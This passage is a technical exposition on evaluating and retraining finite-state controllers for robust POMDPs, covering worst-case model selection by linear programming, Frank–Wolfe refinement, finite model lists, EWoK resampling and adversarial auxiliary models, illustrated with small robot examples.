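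The gap can be large. For example, a robot slides down a ramp into one of two rooms that look the same. It lands in room $x$ with probability $p$ in $[0.3, 0.7]$ and otherwise in room $y$. The exit is on the left in $x$ and on the right in $y$, and trying the wrong door carries a penalty of 10. Before the slide, the robot sees a lamp that is red half of the time and green otherwise. After a red lamp, its memory is in a node that makes it try the right-hand door, and after a green lamp, it is in one that makes it try the left-hand door.

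With "right door" in memory, room $x$ costs 10 and room $y$ costs 0, so nature sets $p = 0.7$ and the expected cost is 7. With "left door" in memory the costs are reversed. Nature then sets $p = 0.3$, and the expected cost is again 7. The robust value computed from the chain is therefore 7. But in any single model, $p$ is the same after both lamps, and the expected cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10p + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10(1-p) = 5.$$

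Every model in the set gives 5, so the computed bound is 40 percent too high. The ratio of the computed value to the true worst case can be much larger with more memory. If each of $k$ equally likely nodes has its own costly successor and the intervals are wide, the ratio can approach $k$.

This can distort the loop's comparison of policies. A robot that always tries the right door has a true worst-case expected cost of 7, at $p = 0.7$, and the calculation also gives 7. The robot that follows the lamp has an expected cost of at most 5, yet the calculation gives 7 for it too. The problem disappears if the robot ignores the lamp and tosses a coin after landing in a room. Both rooms then have an expected cost of 5 whatever is in its memory, so the computed value is 5. The two controllers have the same expected cost in every model, but the bound is tighter for the coin because the robot makes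 its random choice after nature has moved, whereas the lamp's result is already in memory when nature chooses.

The bound is exact whenever nature's worst distribution for each state and action is the same in every node. This holds for the alternating controller in the ditch, which uses each action in only one node. With intervals, it also holds if the successors have the same cost order in every node, because the greedy rule depends only on that order. The gap comes from controllers whose memory changes which outcomes are bad.

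Computing the 5 directly would require nature to use the same probabilities in every node. This constraint links different states of the combined chain, so the set is no longer rectangular there and the problem can't be solved one state at a time. The calculation is still trivial in the lamp example because the constraint involves only one number, $p$. In a large model it involves thousands, and Galesloot and colleagues accept the looser bound to keep the evaluation tractable.

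### Static and dynamic nature on the combined chain

Galesloot and colleagues also prove that static and dynamic nature give the same value on the robust Markov chain, so changing nature's choice between two visits to the same pair of state and node does not increase the worst-case cost. If nature always uses the distributions that attain the maxima at the fixed point, the chain's expected costs satisfy the same equation as $V$. Since that equation has only one solution, they equal $V$. Switching distributions later cannot raise the expected cost above $V$, because $V$ already includes the worst possible next step at every pair. For discounted rewards, Grand-Clément shows that a single such fixed choice is the worst for every starting state.

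This is consistent with the result of Bovy and colleagues that the optimal value of a robust POMDP can differ between static and dynamic nature. In their definition, static nature must use the same distribution whenever a state and action recur. On the combined chain, static nature may use a different distribution for each state, node and action, so its choice can depend on the past through the controller's memory. Bovy and colleagues give a small reward problem whose optimal value is $66\tfrac{2}{3}$ against static nature and $65\tfrac{1}{2}$ against dynamic nature, because dynamic nature uses information from earlier observations.

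The cause of the uncertainty therefore determines whether the 7 in the lamp example is too cautious. If $p$ depends on the slope of the ramp, it is the same after a red lamp as after a green one, and 5 is the right answer. If whatever changes $p$ could also depend on the lamp, a cost of 7 is possible. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for uncertain sensors. When sensor errors may depend on the entire history, it is enough to consider errors that depend on the controller's current node. The combined chain then gives the exact worst case in polynomial time. When the errors must stay fixed, the paper's algorithm can take exponential time.

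Kraske and colleagues also ask how wrong the sensor model can be before a given policy's value falls below a threshold. Allowing a larger error can only make the worst case worse, so they find the limit by bisection, evaluating the policy at each trial size. The same idea works for transition probabilities. If the two-route robot's average cost must be at most 4.5, the short route is acceptable up to $p = 0.35$, which is 0.1 above the nominal value. This calculation is useful when the designer has a policy but no reliable uncertainty set.

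A policy's robust value also doesn't show how much better another policy could do. The best robust value for an agent that sees the full state gives a bound, since no policy with less information can beat it. This bound may be weak. A robot that could tell the rooms apart would incur no penalty, but no policy without that information can guarantee a penalty below 5. *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* (Krale, Bovy and colleagues, 2025) adapts two standard bounds from ordinary POMDPs to estimate how far a policy is from optimal, and evaluates policies by solving an equivalent MDP.

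### Recurrent networks and simulation

The method requires a finite number of memory nodes. A recurrent network stores its memory as a vector of real numbers, and in principle every history of observations can lead to a different vector. The aircraft-avoidance task used by Galesloot and colleagues has 13,552 states and 37 observations. A controller with nine nodes gives a chain of 121,968 state-node pairs, which a computer can handle easily. With a network, up to 69 million observation sequences are possible after five steps, each of which may produce its own vector. The number keeps growing with the length of the trip, so no finite table of $V$ can cover them all.

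Researchers therefore usually estimate a network's performance by simulation, as Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The program fixes one model, runs the policy many times and averages the costs. The error after $n$ runs is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each additional digit of precision requires a hundred times as many runs. On the short route with $p = 0.4$, a trip costs either 1 or 11. After 1,000 trips the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.3, and reducing it to 0.03 takes 100,000 trips.

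Simulation can expose a bad policy. If the average cost on some model in the set is 5, the policy's worst case is at least about 5, subject to sampling error. Simulation cannot provide an upper bound, because a model that nobody simulated may be worse. Random draws are likely to miss such models. If the set is defined by ten independent intervals, a uniformly random model has a one in ten billion chance of falling in the worst tenth of all ten. A deliberate search for bad models does better, but it still yields only a lower bound on the worst case. Simulation can also miss rare events, even when the model is right. An accident with a probability of one in 10,000 per trip has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 trips, yet if its cost is high enough, it may account for most of the expected cost.

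Galesloot et al. and Hudák et al. both avoid this problem by extracting a finite-state controller from the trained network and evaluating the controller instead. The resulting guarantee covers only the controller, so a designer who needs the guarantee has to deploy the controller rather than the network. If the extraction is poor, the controller may behave quite differently from the network, and its robust value is then weak evidence of how the network would perform.

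## Selecting the adversarial model with a linear program

Robust policy evaluation finds a worst distribution for every combination of state, memory node and action, but retraining needs one ordinary model with a single distribution for each state and action. Galesloot and colleagues select this model with a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns.

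### The program

The unknowns are the probabilities $\bar T(s' \mid s,a)$ of the model to be selected, one for each state, action and possible successor. Let $V$ be the robust values from the evaluation, and let $\ell$ and $u$ be the bounds of the probability intervals. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\bar T}\quad & \sum_{s,a,s'} \bar T(s' \mid s,a)\; w(s,a,s')\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s'} \bar T(s' \mid s,a) = 1 \quad \text{for every } s, a\\
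& \ell(s' \mid s,a) \le \bar T(s' \mid s,a) \le u(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every } s, a, s'
\end{aligned}$$

with the coefficients

$$w(s,a,s') = \sum_{n} \delta(a \mid n, O(s))\; V(\langle s', \eta(n, O(s))\rangle).$$

The constraints require each distribution to sum to 1 and stay within its intervals. The coefficient $w(s,a,s')$ measures how much nature gains by sending the agent from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. Its factor $V$ is the robust cost of continuing from $s'$ with the controller's next memory node. The factor $\delta$ is the probability that the controller takes action $a$ in node $n$, and the sum runs over all memory nodes. The immediate cost $C(s,a)$ doesn't appear because it doesn't depend on $s'$.

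The program is linear only because the evaluation has already fixed the values $V$. The true cost of a policy depends on products of the model's probabilities, such as the chance of slipping on one step and again on the next, and maximizing these products directly is much harder.

For the two-route robot with the policy "short", there is one memory node, the ditch has a value of 10 and the goal a value of 0. The objective reduces to

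$$10 \cdot p + 0 \cdot r,$$

so the program sets $p$ to 0.4, the top of its interval. The coefficient of $r$ is zero because the robot never takes the long route.

For other polytopes, only the constraints change. For an L1 ball of radius $d$ around the nominal distribution $\hat T$, the program has an extra unknown $e(s')$ for each successor, with the constraints $-e(s') \le \bar T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat T(s' \mid s,a) \le e(s')$ and $\sum_{s'} e(s') \le d$. Each $e(s')$ is then at least the absolute difference between the two probabilities.

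### One distribution for all memory nodes

Retraining directly on the evaluation's separate distributions for each memory node would be awkward for two reasons. Galesloot and colleagues recluster their network's memory in every round, so the nodes of one controller don't correspond to those of the next. A planner for ordinary POMDPs also requires probabilities that depend only on the state and action.

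Adding the old controller's node to the environment's state could keep the dependence, since the node changes only with the observations. With nine nodes, this could make the state space nine times as large. It would also train the new policy against an environment that depends on the memory of a controller no longer in use.

The program avoids this by using the same unknown $\bar T(s' \mid s,a)$ for all nodes. This corresponds to a game in which nature sees the state and the action but not the agent's memory, an interpretation that Galesloot and colleagues mention in the earlier version of their paper. Nature then has to compromise whenever the worst-case distribution differs between nodes.

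The action with three successors from the evaluation example shows such a compromise. Its intervals were $[0.1, 0.5]$, $[0.2, 0.6]$ and $[0.1, 0.4]$, and the successors cost 10, 4 and 1 after the first node but 1, 4 and 10 after the second. If the controller always plays the action in both nodes, the coefficients are 11, 8 and 11. One optimal distribution is 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, which gives expected costs of 6.1 and 4.3, compared with 6.7 and 6.1 under the worst distribution for each node separately. If the controller plays the action with probability 0.4 in the second node, the coefficients become 10.4, 5.6 and 5, and the program returns 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, the worst distribution for the first node.

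When the real environment is dynamic, a policy trained on a single fixed model may never have trained against the behaviour that determines its robust value. The loop's guarantee still holds because its evaluation step covers the dynamic case. Krale and colleagues found that an optimal policy for some robust POMDPs can be computed by considering only a subset of nature's policies, and they built three benchmarks where naive nature policies are not enough.

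### A small problem for each state and action

Each unknown appears in one term of the objective, and each constraint involves one state-action pair. The program therefore splits into independent problems of the form

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{T}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, w(s,a,s').$$

For intervals, the greedy rule solves each of these exactly, using the coefficients $w$ in place of the successors' costs. With five actions per state, the aircraft-avoidance task gives at most 67,760 small sorting problems. Galesloot and colleagues instead pass the whole program to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

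The split depends on (s,a)-rectangularity. In the example of the drone in a steady wind, the delay probabilities on the two legs add up to 0.5. The designer could write this as one more linear constraint. The problem would still be a linear program, but the solver would have to handle the two legs together.

### Why the result is a heuristic

With one memory node, the program finds an exact worst model if the controller gives every action a positive probability or the designer ignores the actions the controller never plays. In each state, the program and the robust Bellman equation then maximize the same sums, so the selected distributions attain the maxima at the fixed point, and the policy's cost on the selected model equals its robust value. The same is true with several nodes if, for each state and action, one distribution is worst in all the nodes that give the action a positive probability.

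In other cases there is no such guarantee, and Galesloot and colleagues call the result "a heuristic for the worst possible value". They define a pessimistic model as one that maximizes the expected next value, a vector with an entry for every pair of state and memory node. Different entries can require different distributions, so there may be no model that maximizes them all. The program instead maximizes their sum. This problem always has a solution, but it gives every memory node the same weight, however often the controller is in it.

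Equal weights can produce a badly chosen model. Suppose the lamp at the top of the ramp is red 90 percent of the time, and the wrong door carries a penalty of 10 in room $x$ and 20 in room $y$. As before, the robot tries the right-hand door after a red lamp, which is wrong in $x$, and the left-hand door after a green one, which is wrong in $y$. The probability $p$ of landing in $x$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. The program's coefficients are 10 for room $x$ and 20 for room $y$, so it makes $y$ as likely as possible and sets $p = 0.3$. But the robot's expected cost is

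$$0.9 \times 10p + 0.1 \times 20(1-p) = 2 + 7p,$$

which is 4.1 at $p = 0.3$ and 6.9 at $p = 0.7$. The program has selected the model on which the policy does *best*. A rare node with a large penalty outweighed a common node with a smaller one.

The coefficient also includes terms for nodes that never occur in the state. Galesloot and colleagues remove nodes that the controller cannot reach, but a node that it uses in other states may be impossible in this one.

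The values $V$ can also mislead, because the evaluation lets nature choose differently in each node. Suppose the robot resets its memory at a fork. With probability $q$ in $[0.2, 0.8]$ it then reaches the original lamp and ramp, whose robust value is 7 although every single model gives 5. Otherwise it enters a corridor that always costs 6. Because 7 is greater than 6, the program sets $q = 0.8$, for a real expected cost of $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 6 = 5.2$. The worst single model has $q = 0.2$ and a cost of 5.8. Better weights would not help here, because the memory at the fork makes no difference and the error is in the value of the ramp.

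### Weighting by visits

Both errors disappear if the program uses quantities computed for an actual model. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) describes how to search for the worst fixed model when the uncertainty set jointly constrains the transition probabilities of different states. Requiring the same distribution in every memory node is a constraint of this kind on the combined chain. The paper deals with discounted costs and memoryless policies. The version below adapts the approach to finite-state controllers and goal-reaching costs, and appears in neither that paper nor the one by Galesloot and colleagues.

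For a fixed controller, let $J(T)$ be its expected cost in model $T$, and let $V_T(\langle s,n\rangle)$ be its expected remaining cost from a pair of state and node. Let $m_T(\langle s,n\rangle)$ be the expected number of visits to that pair before the goal. For any two models $T$ and $T'$ in which the controller reaches the goal with probability one,

$$J(T) - J(T') = \sum_{s,n} m_T(\langle s,n\rangle) \sum_{a} \delta(a \mid n,O(s)) \sum_{s'} \left[T(s' \mid s,a) - T'(s' \mid s,a)\right] V_{T'}(\langle s', n'\rangle),$$

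where $n' = \eta(n,O(s))$. To see why, let the environment follow $T$ for the first $k$ steps and $T'$ from then on. Raising $k$ by one changes the distribution at a single step. The expected cost changes by the probability of being at each pair at that step, times the two inner sums. Adding these changes over all $k$ turns the probabilities into expected visits and takes the cost from $J(T')$ to $J(T)$.

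If $T$ is close to $T'$, the visit counts are nearly the same in both models. The rate at which the cost changes as nature shifts probability to $s'$ is therefore

$$g(s,a,s') = \sum_{n} m_{T'}(\langle s,n\rangle)\; \delta(a \mid n,O(s))\; V_{T'}(\langle s', \eta(n,O(s))\rangle).$$

This is the gradient of $J$ at $T'$. It has the same form as $w$, but each node's term now has the node's visit count as its weight, and the values are the controller's costs in $T'$ instead of the robust values. The linear program can use $g$ directly, which gives the following procedure, known as the Frank–Wolfe method:

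1. Start with any model $T'$ in the set, such as the nominal model or the original program's result.
2. Solve two systems of linear equations, one for the values $V_{T'}$ and one for the visit counts $m_{T'}$.
3. Solve the linear program with $g$ in place of $w$, and call the result $\bar T$.
4. Compute the gap $\sum_{s,a,s'} g(s,a,s')\left[\bar T(s' \mid s,a) - T'(s' \mid s,a)\right]$. Stop if it is close to zero, because no small change within the set then raises the cost noticeably.
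5. Otherwise, replace $T'$ with the mixture $(1-\alpha)T' + \alpha \bar T$, trying several step sizes $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and keeping the one with the highest cost. Return to step 2.

The mixture stays in the uncertainty set because the set is convex. In the example with the mostly red lamp, suppose the method starts from the badly chosen $p = 0.3$. The robot is at the top of the ramp with a red lamp 0.9 times per trip on average and a green lamp 0.1 times. The coefficients are $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for room $x$ and $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ for room $y$, so the program now chooses $p = 0.7$. The gap is $0.4 \times (9 - 2) = 2.8$, and a full step raises the cost from 4.1 to the true worst case of 6.9. At the fork, the values in any single model are 5 for the ramp and 6 for the corridor, so the method moves to $q = 0.2$ and finds the worst case of 5.8.

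The procedure can still stop at a model that is not the worst. Suppose the robot slides down the ramp twice, with $p$ in $[0.3, 0.8]$. The first slide has no cost. On the second, the robot tries the door that would have been wrong in the first room, so it incurs a cost of 10 if it lands in the same room again. The expected cost is $10\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right]$. At $p = 0.4$ the gradient is negative, so small steps lower $p$ to 0.3, where the cost is 5.8 and no small change allowed by the range raises it. The worst model is $p = 0.8$, with a cost of 6.8. Running the procedure from several starting points is a precaution that takes little computation. Another is to include a full step among the sizes tried in step 5, although in this example the full step also leads to $p = 0.3$.

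For discounted costs, Li and colleagues prove that their version reaches a gap of $\epsilon$ within a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. They also bound the distance to the true worst case by a quantity that grows with how far the set is from rectangular. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state, which is false for a task that ends at a goal. The guarantee also uses a tiny step size, about 0.0003 for costs between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a gap of 1, so trying several sizes is more practical.

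Their other algorithm adds random noise to each gradient step to help the search escape poor local solutions. On average, it comes within any chosen distance of the worst case, but the guarantee requires a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. Faster exact methods exist for special uncertainty sets. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) cites a polynomial-time evaluation method for a family of sets with a joint L1 bound, but that bound is a different kind of restriction from requiring equal probabilities in all memory nodes.

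The original program needs less computation because it reuses values that the evaluation has already produced. Each Frank–Wolfe round solves two linear systems with one equation per pair, or about 122,000 equations each for the aircraft task with nine nodes. A compromise is to keep the robust values and compute visit counts once, on the nominal model. This corrects the choice in the example with the mostly red lamp but not the one at the fork. How much a more accurate selection would improve the final policies is unclear, since the baselines of Galesloot and colleagues train on fixed or random models, not on models selected in other adversarial ways.

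### Actions the policy never plays

If no memory node ever plays an action in some state, all of that action's coefficients are zero, so every distribution in its uncertainty set is optimal for the program and the solver can return any of them. Grand-Clément notes more generally that a policy's worst-case model need not be unique, because nature can choose anything where the policy never goes. This doesn't affect evaluation, since the worst-case cost is the same, but it matters a great deal for retraining because the next policy may try the actions that the current one avoids.

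In the first round of the two-route example, the arbitrary value of $r$ does no harm, because with $p = 0.4$ the long route is cheaper for every $r$ in its interval. In the second round, the policy is "long". The program sets $r = 0.1$, and now $p$ is arbitrary. The outcome of retraining depends on it:

| Value of $p$ | Where it could come from | Cost of short | Cost of long | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
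| 0.1 | A corner of the set, typical of the simplex method | 2 | 4 | Short |
| 0.25 | The nominal model, or an interior-point solver | 3.5 | 4 | Short |
| 0.4 | The short route's own worst case | 5 | 4 | Long |

If $p$ is below 0.3, the robot switches back to the short route, which has a robust value of 5. The program then raises $p$ to 0.4, the robot returns to the long route, and this cycle can repeat until the loop ends. The loop still reports the long route because it keeps the policy with the best robust value. But the extra rounds achieve nothing, and a network that trains continuously receives conflicting training signals. Filling the gap with nominal probabilities would not prevent this, as the middle row shows.

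The remedy is to give each unplayed action its own worst case. For every state-action pair whose action probability is zero in all nodes, choose

$$\bar T(\cdot \mid s,a) \in \arg\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{T}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, U(s'),$$

where $U(s')$ is an estimate of the cost of continuing from $s'$. For the robot, $U$ is 10 in the ditch and 0 at the goal, so $p = 0.4$. The long route is then the best policy for the selected model, and the selected model is a worst one for the long route. Neither side has a reason to change. The current policy's cost on the model stays the same, because it never plays the actions concerned.

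The remedy uses a construction from fully observed problems. Nature chooses the worst distribution for every state-action pair, whether or not the policy takes that action. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses this construction in the fully observed setting.

The simplest choice of $U$ is the sum of the current controller's robust values, $\sum_n V(\langle s', \eta(n,O(s))\rangle)$, which treats every node as playing the action once. However, the current controller may act badly in states it has never had to visit. Suppose an unplayed action leads to state $A$ or state $B$. The current controller would incur a cost of 50 from $A$ and 10 from $B$, but a competent one would incur only 2 from $A$. The current controller's values make nature favour $A$, and the action then looks attractive in retraining because the new policy can handle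 $A$ at low cost. In such cases, the optimal robust values for an agent that sees the full state are a better choice for $U$. They are 2 for $A$ and 10 for $B$, so nature favours $B$. Galesloot and colleagues already compute these values as a lower bound in their experiments. These values don't account for the added cost of not knowing the state, so they can also rank successors wrongly when missing information is the main difficulty.

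The published method largely avoids the problem because its controllers compute action probabilities with a softmax layer, which makes every probability positive. If such a controller takes the short route with probability 0.01, the ditch has a coefficient of $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$, which is enough for the program to set $p = 0.4$. But if a very confident network gives the short route a probability of $10^{-9}$, the coefficient is $10^{-8}$, well below Gurobi's default tolerance of $10^{-6}$, so the solver may treat it as zero. The greedy rule is safer here because it depends only on the order of the coefficients. The problem returns in full if the designer rounds the controller to deterministic actions or uses a planner that produces deterministic controllers, which the framework allows.

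Visit weighting makes the fix more important. The original program gives nonzero weight to an action the controller would play in a state, even if it never reaches that state. Weighting by visit counts makes that weight zero, so the distributions for all unreached states become arbitrary and the designer has to fill them in as well.

### Checking the selected model

Before solving, a program can confirm that each state-action pair has at least one valid distribution. For intervals, the lower bounds must sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. After solving, it should check the returned probabilities against the same constraints. Solvers accept small violations, by default up to $10^{-6}$ in Gurobi, so a transition with a lower bound smaller than that can be assigned probability zero. If that transition was the only way out of a ditch, the goal becomes unreachable and the expected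 cost infinite.

The most informative check is to evaluate the current policy on the selected model. This takes one system of linear equations on the combined chain, and the result must satisfy

$$J(\pi, \bar T) \;\le\; \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} J(\pi, T) \;\le\; \text{robust value}.$$

A cost above the robust value means something is wrong, perhaps a programming error or an evaluation that stopped too early. In the slow ditch of the previous section, the iteration stopped at 990, and comparing this with the policy's exact cost of 1,000 on the worst model shows that it stopped too early.

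The designer can also compare this cost with the policy's cost on the nominal model and on the models selected in earlier rounds. In the example with the mostly red lamp, the policy's cost is 4.1 on the selected model and 5.5 on the nominal model, where $p = 0.5$. A supposedly adversarial model that is easier than the nominal one should not be used for retraining, and the designer can instead use the available model with the highest cost.

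If the cost equals the robust value, the selected model is an exact worst case and the bound is tight. A gap can mean that the selection is poor, the bound is loose, or both. In the same example, the robust value is $0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 14 = 7.7$, so the gap is 3.6. Running the Frank–Wolfe method from the selected model raises the cost to 6.9, so 2.8 of the gap comes from the selection. The remaining 0.8 comes from the evaluation, which lets nature use $p = 0.7$ after a red lamp and $p = 0.3$ after a green one.

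## Selecting an adversarial model when the linear program does not apply

The linear program needs an uncertainty set defined by linear inequalities, a finite table of transitions, and a robust value for every pair of state and memory node. Many problems lack at least one of these. For example, the set may be a list of separate models or a KL ball with a curved boundary, or the environment may be a physics simulator with infinitely many states. Other methods can still find models on which the current policy does badly, although most of these methods are approximate.

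### Finite lists of models

The earlier example of ten doors has 1,024 models. A linear program that treats each state and action separately could make a door shut for a robot coming from one side and open for a robot coming from the other. None of the 1,024 models contains such a door. Evaluating the policy on every model avoids this error but takes 1,024 evaluations per round.

In their method for finite sets, robust finite-memory policy gradients, Galesloot and colleagues save most of this work by merging the transitions that models have in common. For a given state $s$ and action $a$, they treat models $i$ and $j$ as equivalent if the action has the same effect and the same reward in both:

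$$T_i(\cdot \mid s,a) = T_j(\cdot \mid s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad R_i(s,a) = R_j(s,a).$$

Equivalent models share one *variant* of the action. Suppose each of the ten doors affects two state-action pairs, one on either side. Each of these 20 pairs has two variants, "open" and "shut", so 40 variants replace 20,480 table entries. Every other pair has a single variant, because the doors don't affect it. The *quotient POMDP* has the same states and observations as the original models, and its actions are the variants.

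With the controller fixed, the quotient POMDP becomes an MDP in which nature makes the choices. From state $s$ and memory node $n$, the controller draws an action $a$, and the process moves to an intermediate state $\langle s,n,a\rangle$. Nature then picks a variant of $a$, which determines the next state, and the controller updates its memory. If nature could pick freely every time, it could again combine choices from different models, such as shutting a door on one side only. Galesloot and colleagues therefore use PAYNT, a verification tool, to find the worst set of choices belonging to a single model.

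One of the techniques in PAYNT, abstraction refinement, works as follows:

1. Solve the MDP with nature free to pick any variant. The result is a bound on the worst case over the whole list.
2. If all the picks belong to one model, that model attains the bound, so it is the worst one.
3. If they don't, split the list in two at a point where the picks conflict, and repeat the procedure on each part.
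4. Discard any part whose bound is no worse than the result for a model already found.

Suppose the list for the robot that follows the lamp has two models, $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.7$. If nature can choose a model separately after each lamp color, the bound is 7, as in the robust Markov chain. Nature picks different models after a red and a green lamp, so the search splits the list. Each part then has one model with an expected cost of 5, which is the exact worst case.

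Adding ten gates that may each be open or shut increases the list to 2,048 models. If the robot meets each gate in only one state and memory node, the search still takes only three solves, because nature makes a single choice for each gate, so its choices there cannot conflict. When conflicts are common, the search may have to split the list many times, and at worst it checks every model.

The models on the list may have different possible transitions. For example, a door can be shut in one model and open in another. Graph preservation rules this out for intervals. But the goal must be reachable from every state in each model, and the controller must give every action a positive probability.

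Galesloot and colleagues specify the list of models by writing one program that leaves some values, such as the position of an obstacle, as *holes*. Each way of filling the holes gives one model. Their largest list, for an electronic component that switches between power modes, has about 131,000 models of 737 states each. Their largest state space has about 13,000 states, in a list of 1,600 models. Selection takes a lot of computation, so they take ten gradient steps on each selected model to keep evaluation to at most 75 percent of the computing time.

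Merging helps only if the models share many transitions. A thousand models fitted to a thousand separate data sets would have slightly different probabilities everywhere, so nearly every pair would need a thousand variants.

A list can also approximate an interval, but the endpoints alone may not be enough. Suppose a robot slides down the ramp twice and receives a penalty of 10 if it lands in different rooms, with $p$ fixed in $[0.3, 0.8]$. Its expected penalty is $20p(1-p)$, which is 4.2 at $p = 0.3$ and 3.2 at $p = 0.8$, but 5 at $p = 0.5$. A finer grid can include values near 0.5, but the number of models grows quickly. Five values for each of six unknown probabilities give 15,625 models.

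### Resampling a simulator's next states

The worst distribution in a KL ball is easy to compute from a table of probabilities, but most simulators provide only sampled next states. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, instead choose among several samples. They call the method EWoK, for "estimated worst kernel", where "kernel" means transition function. Their agent maximizes reward, so nature now favours next states with low values.

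For a fixed policy with robust value $V$, they show that a worst model in the KL ball has the form

$$\bar T(s' \mid s,a) = \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp\left(-\frac{V(s') - \omega_{sa}}{\kappa_{sa}}\right).$$

The threshold $\omega_{sa}$ separates the successors that become more likely from those that become less likely. Here $\kappa_{sa}$ is a temperature, although the earlier definition used the same symbol for the radius of the ball. A lower temperature shifts more probability to bad successors. The probabilities must sum to 1 and their KL divergence from the nominal distribution must equal the radius, and these two conditions determine $\omega_{sa}$ and $\kappa_{sa}$.

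EWoK approximates this distribution during training:

1. The policy plays an action in the current state.
2. The simulator draws $N$ possible next states $s^1, \dots, s^N$ from that same state and action.
3. The program picks one of them, with probability proportional to $\exp(-(V(s^i) - \bar V)/\kappa)$, where $\bar V$ is the average value of the $N$ states.
4. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy and the value estimate $V$ on the chosen transitions.

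Suppose three samples have values of 10, 5 and 0, and $\kappa = 5$. The average is 5, so the weights are $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.72$. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The expected value falls from 5 under equal probabilities to about 2.1.

Wang and colleagues approximate the threshold with the average. They prove that the threshold is at most the nominal expected value, and in the example its exact value is about 3.5. Using the average instead does not affect the resampling, because subtracting a constant from every value multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

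Using one temperature everywhere has more serious consequences. In the example, the KL divergence from equal probabilities is 0.27, but if the values were 1, 0.5 and 0, the same temperature would give 0.003. A fixed $\kappa$ therefore penalizes KL divergence without limiting it, and the adversarial probabilities deviate most where the successors' values differ most. The policy trains against a model that is close to a worst case, but not the worst case within a KL ball whose radius the designer chose.

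The number of samples also limits resampling. The program can pick a next state only if it appears among the $N$ samples, so resampling can make a state at most $N$ times as likely as before. Suppose an accident has a nominal probability of 0.01 and a value of 0, and every other outcome has a value of 10. With $\kappa = 2$, the exact formula raises the accident's probability to 0.60, but resampling with ten samples raises it only to about 0.09. Rare disasters are often the reason for robust training, and this method underweights them unless $N$ is large. Wang and colleagues used 10 or 15 samples in their main experiments. They found that a small number limits the benefit, but increasing it doesn't always help.

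The simulator must also be random, because a deterministic one returns the same next state $N$ times and leaves nothing to choose from. Wang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the position of a cart in one task and to the actions of a walking robot in the others. The choice of noise determines which errors training can cover. Noise on the actions can reproduce the effect of a motor that pulls to one side, but not directly that of a longer leg. They also tested the policies on changed leg lengths, so the hope is that protection against one kind of error carries over to others.

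The worst model and the robust value depend on each other. For a fixed policy, Wang and colleagues resolve this with policy iteration on nature's side, using KL balls instead of intervals. They prove that each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. The proof assumes exact values and the right temperature for every state-action pair, so it doesn't cover a neural network that estimates $V$ while the policy changes.

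Gai and Shi (2026) face the same circularity in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, where several agents learn at once. They maintain two sets of value estimates, an optimistic one to update the policies and a pessimistic one to approximate the adversarial model. They prove that the average loss from learning this way shrinks towards zero for uncertainty sets based on total variation distance (half the L1 distance) and values that are linear in known features.

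EWoK's main practical requirement is a simulator that can return to the same state and sample the next state again. Most software simulators can do this, and on the walking tasks the repeated sampling added about an hour to training runs of five or six hours. A physical robot cannot take the same step ten times from exactly the same position. Wang and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest drawing the samples from a learned model of the environment instead.

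### An adversarial network beside a learned model

A neural network can also take nature's role directly. It proposes the transitions and is trained to lower the policy's return while the policy is trained to raise it. Without limits, the network would soon make every action fail, so the important design choice is how to restrain it.

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, start from an algorithm that learns its own model of the environment. This nominal model $p$ is a network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. A second network $g$ receives the state, the action and the first network's output, and returns a shifted Gaussian. The policy then trains on transitions from $g$. In effect, the second network minimizes

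$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, p) + c\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence and $c$ is a weight that the designer sets. The first term penalizes departures from the nominal model, and the second rewards the adversary for transitions that are bad for the policy. The program follows the gradient of the second term by making sampled transitions less likely if they have high returns and more likely if they have low ones. The KL term has an exact formula because both distributions are Gaussian.

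Suppose the next state is a position with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the value rises by 10 per unit of distance. With $c = 1$, the adversary does best to shift the average position back by 0.1, at a KL divergence of 0.5. If the value rises by 20 per unit, the shift becomes 0.2 and the divergence 2. Doubling the slope quadruples the divergence, so $c$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence, like the temperature in EWoK, and doesn't keep the adversary inside a ball of fixed radius.

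The right weight also depends heavily on the task. Herremans and colleagues used 0.3 for balancing a pendulum, 0.004 for a one-legged hopping robot and 0.001 for a two-legged walking robot. The method does not ensure that the task remains possible if $c$ is too large. For the hopping robot, the learned changes at least look like plausible difficulties. The adversary makes the torso rotate faster and the leg joints move more slowly, which makes the robot harder to control.

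Unlike resampling, this method works with ordinary experience and never has to return the real environment to an earlier state. But the KL term measures the distance from the *learned* model. If that model is wrong about some part of the environment, the adversary's transitions there may be far from anything that could really happen, even if the measured divergence is small.

### Enforcing a KL budget

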